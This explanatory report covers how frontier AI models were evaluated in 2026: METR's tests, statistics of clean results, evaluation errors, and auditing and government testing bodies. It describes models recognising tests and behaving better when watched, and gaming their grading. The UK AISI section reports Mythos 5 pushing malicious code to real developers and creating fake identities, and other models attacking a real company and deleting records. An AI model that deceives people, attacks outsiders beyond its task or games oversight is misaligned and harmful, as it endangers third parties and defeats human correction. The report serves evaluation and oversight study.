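METR, one of the two groups that assessed the models in the Hugging Face incident, tested three successive Anthropic models in 2026. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to establish an upper limit on the model's ability. To do that, testers need tasks that are clearly easier than the dangerous work and that the model still fails. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR could not establish a limit. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and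 reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success.

To evaluate Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had 10 business days of access to run a few tests of its own. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, in which competitors rewrite the training code for a small language model so that it trains faster. Human programmers have competed at this for some time, so METR could compare the model's improvements with theirs.

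METR (2026) recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, based largely on a strong result on the same speedrun. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research but thought this unlikely.

The tests do not cover the stages between helping with research and replacing researchers. A few days before the release, METR published a separate report, based on much more internal information, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI made research about 1.9 times as fast, possibly as much as 3 times. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz disputes this, although he accepts the company's decision on biology.

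The estimate doesn't prove Mowshowitz right, since a company can work nearly twice as fast while people still direct everything. But it measures something that a set of 38 tasks cannot, so for this danger a developer's own records of how its staff work may be better evidence than a benchmark. OpenAI's ratings in November show why each version needs its own assessment. The company rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and rated GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, below High.

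### Behaviour evaluations

Testers often study how a model tends to behave by giving it tasks that are hard to complete honestly. In one test in the GPT-6 Astra card, the model has a broken search tool, and testers check whether it deceives the user when it cannot look something up. In another, it works on hard problems from ExploitGym, the security test from the Hugging Face incident, with access to a honeypot (a deliberately planted temptation). OpenAI also tests whether agents look for messages from other agents, as the models in that incident did.

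Invented scenarios can reveal a model's bad tendencies, but they don't reliably show how often those tendencies will appear in normal use. To forecast how often, OpenAI simulates the model's deployment using internal traffic from Codex, its coding tool. Requests from its own staff are more realistic than invented ones, but programmers at an AI company are not typical users.

Google built tests that tempted Gemini 4 Argon to sabotage safety monitoring. Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the model did not sabotage the monitoring, although in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading.

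Such tests produce far more conversations than people can read, so developers use other models as judges. In Anthropic's automated audit, an investigator uses tools that reveal some of the tested model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on several traits. A score of 6 or more means the trait affected something the model did. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more for treating the situation as a test.

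Developers also revise their tests, which makes it harder to compare models. On 22 September, less than three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) noted in the online card that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. Without those results, later models' scores on the new tests could not have been compared with Astra's.

### What a clean result proves

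Suppose testers run 300 independent trials of a behaviour evaluation and the model never misbehaves. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^300. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A model that fails once in every hundred uses would still pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty. The true failure rate of a model that passes may be far lower than 1%, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. At a rate of 1%, 10 million uses would produce about 100,000 failures.

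Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

| Trials with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

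If each trial cost $5 in computing and grading, the three million trials in the last row would cost $15 million, the entire hypothetical annual evaluation budget. Developers can afford that many trials only if each one is short and a program can grade it, so nobody could run three million biology exercises with expert teams.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers reach 300 by running 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, they have only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit rises to about 9.5%. A system card that reports "no failures in 300 trials" should therefore also give the number of different scenarios.

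Attackers break the second assumption because they look for requests that work. Even an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts at random would have a 63% chance of getting past a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts. Safeguard testers therefore spend much of their time searching for weaknesses. This can find a serious flaw that random sampling would miss, but it doesn't show how often the safeguard fails.

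The harm from 100,000 failures depends on the type of failure. A false statement that the model checked a spreadsheet usually does little harm. But if one failure in 10,000 led to a serious cyberattack, there would be ten attacks.

### What a basic evaluation would include

Judging by current practice, even a basic evaluation of a frontier model would need:

- a threat model for cyberattacks, for biological and chemical weapons, and for loss of control, with a threshold for each set before testing
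- capability tests on a version that doesn't refuse, with suitable tools, repeated attempts and a stated budget
- a comparison with an earlier model and, where possible, with people working without the model
- behaviour evaluations that report the number of scenarios, trials and failures
- a safeguard test on the version that customers will use
- a written judgement that explains what result would have changed the conclusion

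The leading developers already do most of this. They are least consistent about the last item. For example, the figure for CB-2 and the threshold for the laboratory simulation are missing. Requiring this last item would add almost nothing to the cost of testing, but it would commit companies to decisions they may prefer to keep open.

Anthropic moved in the other direction in February 2026, when it adopted a version of its safety framework that puts less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of an earlier system card, describes this change and the regular risk reports on all the company's models. The change makes sense because when a model does well on every available test, as Mythos 5 largely did on METR's tasks, a fixed pass mark is no longer informative and evaluators have to weigh other evidence.

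However, an overall judgement is easier to sway. Mowshowitz calls such assessments "a function of vibes", though he accepts that they usually lead to good decisions. He also worries that if evaluators mainly ask whether a new model is much more dangerous than the last one, a series of modest improvements could add up to a serious danger without any single release looking alarming. Even a rough threshold protects against this if it is fixed in advance, because it stays the same when the comparison model changes.

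Evaluators also lack an agreed rule for when to stop eliciting. A developer with a release date has a reason to stop early, and an outside tester can always argue that a larger budget might have revealed more. One workable rule would be to keep raising the budget until the scores level off or the cost exceeds what the attacker in the threat model could afford. That limit might be a few thousand dollars per attempt for Larkfield's gang. For a hostile government, it would be too high for any developer to reach before release, so evaluators would have to use the trend in scores to estimate the results at larger budgets.

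## How an evaluation can give the wrong answer

In October, Larkfield's evaluators concluded that their model was below the capability threshold for cyberattacks. If it was actually above the threshold, their result was a *false reassurance*, and the company released a model more dangerous than it knew. If they had instead placed a harmless model above the threshold, the result would have been a *false alarm*, and the company would have spent time and money on unnecessary safeguards. Many sources of error push results mainly in one direction, so an evaluator who knows which ones affected a test can often tell whether the model is more or less dangerous than its score suggests.

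### Ability that testers fail to draw out

Testers who do too little to elicit a model's abilities can make it look safer than it is, because they mistake the limit of their effort for the limit of the model. The clearest sign is a score that is still rising when the budget runs out. Basckeira reports in *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously* that when UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. The score was therefore only a minimum. But the cyber ranges used in the test had no live defenders, so the results overstated the danger to a guarded network. Testers can't assume the two errors cancel out, because the size of each is unknown.

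Behaviour evaluations can also miss misbehaviour if runs end too early. In a simulated test of whether models attack outsiders, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it filled its working memory of one million tokens in 153 of 200 runs, which cut those runs short. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Opus 4.8 might have misbehaved more often in longer runs.

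A larger budget reduces the error but costs more. Publishing the score at several budgets adds almost no expense and lets readers see whether the score had levelled off as the budget grew.

### Abilities added after the test

A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of tools. About a month after the launch of Mythos Preview, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in training. This checkpoint completed the institute's 32-step corporate network range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

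gentic.news reported that the earlier checkpoint had completed the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts. The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally able versions could differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower range is better evidence. Anyone relying on the first results a month later would have thought the model still could not complete it.

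Software added around a model can also change its behaviour. On long tasks, developers often use *compaction*, in which the model summarises its work and continues from the summary. During the July incident described below, some of these summaries wrongly described real people as simulated, and the model continued on that basis. A test too short to fill the model's memory would not reveal this kind of error.

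Developers can reduce the problem by repeating tests at fixed intervals and whenever they add tools or training. They can also set the threshold for dangerous capability low enough to allow for some improvement after testing. If they plan to publish the weights, their tests have to include some further training, because other people will train the model after release.

### Tests that are too easy

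Evaluators usually choose tasks that current models fail, and later models pass them. Basckeira notes that in April 2025 no model could complete UK AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, but by the following year one model had completed both of AISI's cyber ranges. Once every new model passes a fixed danger threshold, the test raises a false alarm for any model that could not carry out a real attack.

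An easy test also hides differences between models. If two models each solve all 50 tasks, they look equally dangerous even if one could do far more. An evaluator who checks only whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one will then wrongly conclude that it isn't. METR had a similar problem when it tested Mythos 5 on its hardest software tasks.

Grouping tasks by difficulty delays the problem. UK AISI reports each model's average success rate at each level of its hacking challenges, so the harder levels can still show differences between models after all of them pass the beginners' level. Eventually evaluators need longer and more realistic tasks, which cost more and may bring the model closer to real systems.

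### Test questions seen in training

Training data from the internet can include test questions and their answers. Suppose a model could answer half the questions in a 200-question biology test without having seen any of them, but it has memorised the answers to 40 of the 200. It gets those 40 right and half of the other 160, so it scores 60% instead of 50%. In a capability evaluation, the higher score makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

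In a behaviour evaluation or a safeguard test, training on the test's scenarios usually has the opposite effect. The model can learn to respond well to those scenarios and still behave badly in new ones, so a good result can be falsely reassuring.

Evaluators can check for either effect by writing new questions of the same difficulty. If the biology model scores 60% on the old set and 50% on the new one, memorisation probably explains the gap. Evaluators can also keep some tests private and out of training, as Anthropic did in September when it measured *biased reasoning*, a model's tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. Anthropic also published the full record of one of its own security incidents so that others could study it. Future models may train on that record, though, so evaluators will need new scenarios to test for the same fault.

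### Too little time

Long tasks limit how much evaluators can learn before a release. Each run in the incidents Anthropic investigated took roughly 10 to 34 hours. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, which is at most 336 hours, including nights and two weekends. Testers can run many attempts at once, but if each takes 34 hours, they have time for at most nine rounds of running the test and fixing its faults.

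Hurried analysis can also be wrong. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during cyber tests. It described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In September, after replaying the runs and examining the models' internal activity, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thought the reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and it regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed a January incident, which Anthropic found in August.

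Both mistakes made the models look safer than they were. More time would have helped, and so would a statement of how long the analysis took. METR's independent investigation of the same incidents has an initial period of eight weeks, which Anthropic and METR can extend.

### Models that recognise a test

UK AISI considers it significantly harder to establish what a model will do than what it can do. One reason is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

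If a model treats its surroundings as simulated, it may take actions it would avoid on a real network, which could cause a false alarm. It may also act more carefully than usual if it recognises that its behaviour is being tested, which would make it look safer than it is. Researchers look for signs of both in the model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

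Anthropic's automated audit also checks the model's internal activity for signs that the model recognises it is being tested. According to cheema, this recognition affected the model's choices in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema mainly criticises Anthropic's system card for giving little or no estimate of how much recognition changed the model's behaviour.

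*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small outside experiment, measured that effect directly. It gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and the comparison used one environment, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

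A simple formula shows how recognition could distort a result:

measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Here r is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, a is how often it misbehaves when it recognises the test, and b is how often it misbehaves when it doesn't. If a is 7%, b is 34% and the model recognises 40% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is about 23%. If a later version has the same a and b but recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to about 10%, even though its behaviour in real use may not have improved.

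Evaluators can estimate how much signs of a test change a model's behaviour by running the same task with and without them. They can also draw tasks from real use and keep checking behaviour after release. More realistic tests help but don't remove the problem, because models sometimes mistake real use for a test. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found models reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

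### The UK AISI test of July 2026

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models on them a total of 122 times, asking each model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff deliberately left internet access on so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. They also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. They did not specifically tell the models to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. A mistake in some of the task instructions also put the intended route to the data off limits.

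In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 tried the permitted routes and failed. It then noticed a test machine contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project there that it expected the machine to download. Mythos 5 submitted a change containing malicious code to the project, whose maintainers had nothing to do with the test, and emailed them while posing as a human user. An outside developer opened some of the model's code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. In response, Mythos 5 created another false identity to vouch for the change, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). A maintainer refused the change, and the model was still pressing for approval when it used up its token budget.

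UK AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July, when general monitoring showed data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One agent had posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that UK AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

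The faulty instructions probably contributed, since an agent that can't solve a task within the rules has more reason to look for a way around them. But they aren't the full explanation, because in some runs agents acted this way on a task they could have solved as intended.

UK AISI and Anthropic then replayed the most serious run without internet access. UK AISI restarted it just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added facts to the model's summary showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. When given about four such facts and asked about the attack, Mythos 5 usually said it would be harmful and out of scope. Even with 16 facts, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

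When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. In 90% of its answers, it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although that was the correct year. All the invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this likely "motivated reasoning" but acknowledge that they lack the training data needed to establish its cause.

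Anthropic started some of its replays earlier, and the timing made a large difference. When replays started early, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, but in only 13% after Anthropic edited its reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. When they started midway through the attack or later, it stopped on its own in 2% of them, and in 5% when edits made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that the model had built up a kind of "momentum". That would also fit UK AISI's results, because those replays began with the attack already under way.

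UK AISI next tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was more widespread.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
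| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5's score is more reassuring. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because attacking would have been wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked impractical. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might well have attacked.

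GPT-6 Astra's score could be too high, because its reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs and it sometimes used that claim to justify an attack. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) still consider its behaviour concerning, since the attacks broke the rules of the exercise even if nobody could be hurt. Early versions of their test, which supplied results for Astra's system card, had the same weakness.

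Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also wrote more often that they might be in a test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training contributed to the improvement, while UK AISI cannot tell whether training or recognition of the test caused it.

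Some of the fall in the attack rate from 60% to 1% seems likely to be real improvement, unless newer models recognise nearly every test without writing so. If Opus 5 attacked as often as Mythos 5 when it did not recognise a test, and never when it did, it would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs to account for the whole fall. The size of the improvement is much less certain. When Anthropic recreated a different incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 took such actions 80% of the time.

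### Tests that endanger outsiders

UK AISI was testing hacking ability when it found that Mythos 5 would deceive strangers to finish a task. Staff learned this by reading what the model had done. If they had recorded only whether it retrieved the data, its most serious run would have counted as a failed attempt. Anthropic's pre-release audits look for bad behaviour but had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. Long, open-ended tasks can therefore reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for, if someone reads the full record.

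The same tasks can harm people who never agreed to take part. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic had meant to run these tests offline, but a set-up error left them connected to the internet.

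UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, which it previously allowed by default. It is also starting to monitor tests live and to check that each task has a permitted solution. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

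Isolating a model can make an evaluation less accurate. A model without internet access may lack tools that a real attacker would have, and an imitation of the internet gives it more clues that it is being tested. Evaluators should accept less accurate results when the alternative is exposing strangers to an attack. A law that requires more capability testing will also lead to more runs with safeguards switched off, so the law should require developers to isolate and monitor those runs.

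### Errors that a light mandate can tolerate

A false alarm mainly burdens the developer, which can investigate the result, explain it in the system card and, under a disclosure law, release the model anyway. A light mandate can therefore still work if capability tests are somewhat too easy, the simulated networks in cyber tests have no defenders, or the model has memorised a few biology answers.

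A false reassurance is harder to correct than a false alarm, because nobody has a reason to recheck a clean result and outsiders may bear the harm. This makes it more serious when testing budgets are low, results are out of date, or a model has trained on the behaviour tests or recognises that it is being tested. Under California's law, no official reviews the evaluation before release, so these errors may remain hidden until something goes wrong.

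Legislators could make evaluation errors easier to find without prescribing the tests. They could require a system card to state which version of the model and which tools the evaluators used, how long they had, and whether scores were still rising when they stopped. The card could also report how often the model recognised a test and how much its behaviour changed when it did. Measuring that change would require extra runs, but the developer already has most of the other information.

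Too many false alarms undermine even a light mandate. If every new model scores above the danger threshold, the warning no longer helps anyone decide which models need stronger safeguards. False alarms also do more harm under stricter laws. If a law barred release after a bad result, a test that was too easy could keep a harmless model off the market until its developer found a better test.

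## Who checks the developer's results

A developer that wrongly concludes its model is safe has little reason to look again, so someone else has to find the mistake. That could be a member of the public reading the system card, a tester the developer invites, an outside auditor or a government body. Suppose one of Larkfield's 20 attempts on its cyber range had completed all 20 steps, which is the company's threshold for a dangerous capability, and its staff left that attempt out of the system card. The chance of anyone finding out depends on what each checker can see and whether they can report it without too much harm to themselves.

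| | Access | Time | Who pays | What they may publish | How independence can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public readers | The system card and the product on sale | No limit, but only after release | Themselves or their employers | Anything | They rely on what the developer chose to disclose |
| Invited testers | Usually the model alone, sometimes internal information | Days or weeks | The developer or other funders | What their agreement allows | A critical tester may not get access again |
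| Outside auditors | The model, internal records and staff | Weeks to years | Usually the developer | Usually a summary or redacted report | The auditor wants the next contract |
| Government testers | What the developer agrees to, except in the EU | Up to 30 days under the US order | Taxpayers | What their government allows | Officials may soften or suppress a result |

### Public readers

Publishing the results takes the developer very little effort and lets anyone criticise them. Readers have found weaknesses this way, as cheema did in how Anthropic handled models that recognise when they are being tested.

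But readers can't examine what the developer left out. Brundage and colleagues argue that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. They also accept that companies should keep some details confidential, since a full account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. Readers of Larkfield's system card couldn't tell that an attempt was missing. An outsider could run a similar test on the finished product, but only once it is on sale, and that version refuses to attack anything.

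### Testers whom the developer invites

Invited testers can examine a model before release, but the developer largely controls the terms. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Some system cards did not name the testers. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 was better, because METR received internal information as well as ten business days with the model.

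Relying on a developer for access can threaten a tester's independence as much as being paid by the developer. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). It still cannot test an unreleased model unless the company agrees.

Personal ties are harder to avoid. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies, while others in the industry answer that the field has always been small and that former employees make good evaluators. Both sides have a point. Barring everyone with a connection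 to a developer would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work, so requiring testers to disclose their connections is more practical.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and a right to publish what they found. Under the proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable.

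Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports criticism of the plan from two specialists. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warned that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expected decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. However, Chiodo also thinks that auditors need conversations with people more than they need documents, and those conversations are difficult to have from outside the building. Rotating the evaluators regularly would keep this access and make friendships with staff less likely. An outside body could decide disputes over redactions.

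A model's behaviour can also depend on who is testing it. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Outside testers should therefore repeat some tests under different apparent identities, especially since newer models' written reasoning no longer shows when they have recognised the user.

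### Auditors and levels of assurance

An auditor checks what a company did against a standard, and looks at its records and staff as well as its models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that such auditing did not yet exist for frontier AI. They proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can still miss |
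|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off, and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, decision records, and staff across the company | Long-running concealment and secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any model, system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
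| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus the hardware, with unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor would largely accept Larkfield's reported results, but might discover the dangerous ability by running other tests. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of Larkfield's evaluations and read some of the logs, and would have a good chance of catching selective reporting. If Larkfield's staff had also falsified the logs, uncovering that would probably take an AAL-3 audit.

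The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It treats the two highest levels as not yet feasible, and its cost estimates are very uncertain. Several of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations could benefit from demand for audits, which is a reason for caution about the recommendations, but the scale is useful whoever does the auditing.

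Most current practice is at AAL-1 or below. Publication alone does not meet AAL-1, and neither does a test through the public product. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 was at roughly the same level, since it combined a short test with information from Anthropic. The later study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research used much more internal information, which brings it closer to AAL-2, but it did not cover the company's safety practices as a whole.

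The audit that Illinois will require from 2028 does not fit neatly on the scale, because the auditor will see unredacted documents, as at AAL-2, but need not test any models. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have close to AAL-3 access. To reach AAL-3 in full, they would also need long-term monitoring, payment from a source other than Anthropic, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted findings.

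Payment will be a particular problem because AI auditors will have few clients. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when an auditor earns most of its revenue from a few large customers. If eight developers need an audit and one firm audits four of them for equal fees, each client provides a quarter of the firm's income from this work. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes a critical report can still hire another auditor the next year. Paying for audits through a levy on all covered developers, similar to New York's fee, would remove the pressure to please clients if a public body chose the auditor.

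### Government testers in Britain and the United States

Government testers don't depend on developers for funding, but in most cases they still need a developer's permission to test its models. The European Commission can demand access to a model, whereas UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, rely on voluntary agreements. Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies have found safety problems in unreleased models, which developers then fixed. In a few cases they also received deeper access than private testers usually get, including internal documents and the reasoning a model writes before answering.

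CAISI's parent body, NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Google, xAI and Microsoft have also submitted models to CAISI, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

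CAISI's new director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, which led to questions from Congress in August. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's and less than the $15 million that the earlier example assumed for a single developer's evaluations.

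Control of the agency is also shifting towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan under which three senior officials would report to the president's science and cyber advisers. Critics fear political staff could change or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others hope the move will bring the agency more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders will struggle to tell while CAISI publishes nothing.

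UK AISI has more money and publishes more, including a detailed account of its own failed test in July. Its weakness is that it mostly examines foreign companies' models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the developers are American companies and the US wanted to secure its own systems first.

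Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute later ran the model in its simulated attack scenarios, but too late to inform the decision to release it. The best-funded government testing body therefore lost its early access to a leading model without any change in the law, which is a strong argument for requiring access by law.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

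Executive Order 14409 created a separate, voluntary route for government testing, limited to cyber capabilities. It directed the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and several other bodies to develop a classified benchmark. A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a *covered frontier model*, and its developer can offer it for a government review of up to 30 days. The government and the developer together choose which "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get the model next.

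The original plan gave the government 90 days, but the White House postponed the signing over worries about American competitiveness and shortened the period. The final text rules out using the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Taft quotes it. Under the order, a company can decline the test or release a model after a worrying result. But the government has used other powers against Anthropic this year, so a developer might hesitate to refuse.

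Officials had until 1 August to write the detailed framework, and on 3 August the White House announced that it was finished. The framework tests models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. The White House had still not released the document on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

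There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn which techniques worry the government most. Those reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework. Without revealing any questions, officials could publish how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how a developer can dispute it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the order, the NSA's director both helps set the standard for covered models and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. If the benchmark is badly designed, no independent expert could notice. The director's dual role matters more because the results are classified.

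The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and cybersecurity staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The proposal would add a useful technical check, though it would slow the process somewhat. The centres would also be much less independent of the government than of the companies, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

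### The White House accord

The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 gives private auditors a larger role. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the signers. The two-page document describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also prevent the model from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
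2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The third layer is broader than the Illinois audit because the auditor must judge whether the controls work, as well as check whether the company followed its own framework. The fourth layer gives the auditor someone to report to other than the managers who want to release the model.

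The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. The text suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

On 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December each would hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. The minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, which is only a target date for the board committee's review meeting. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

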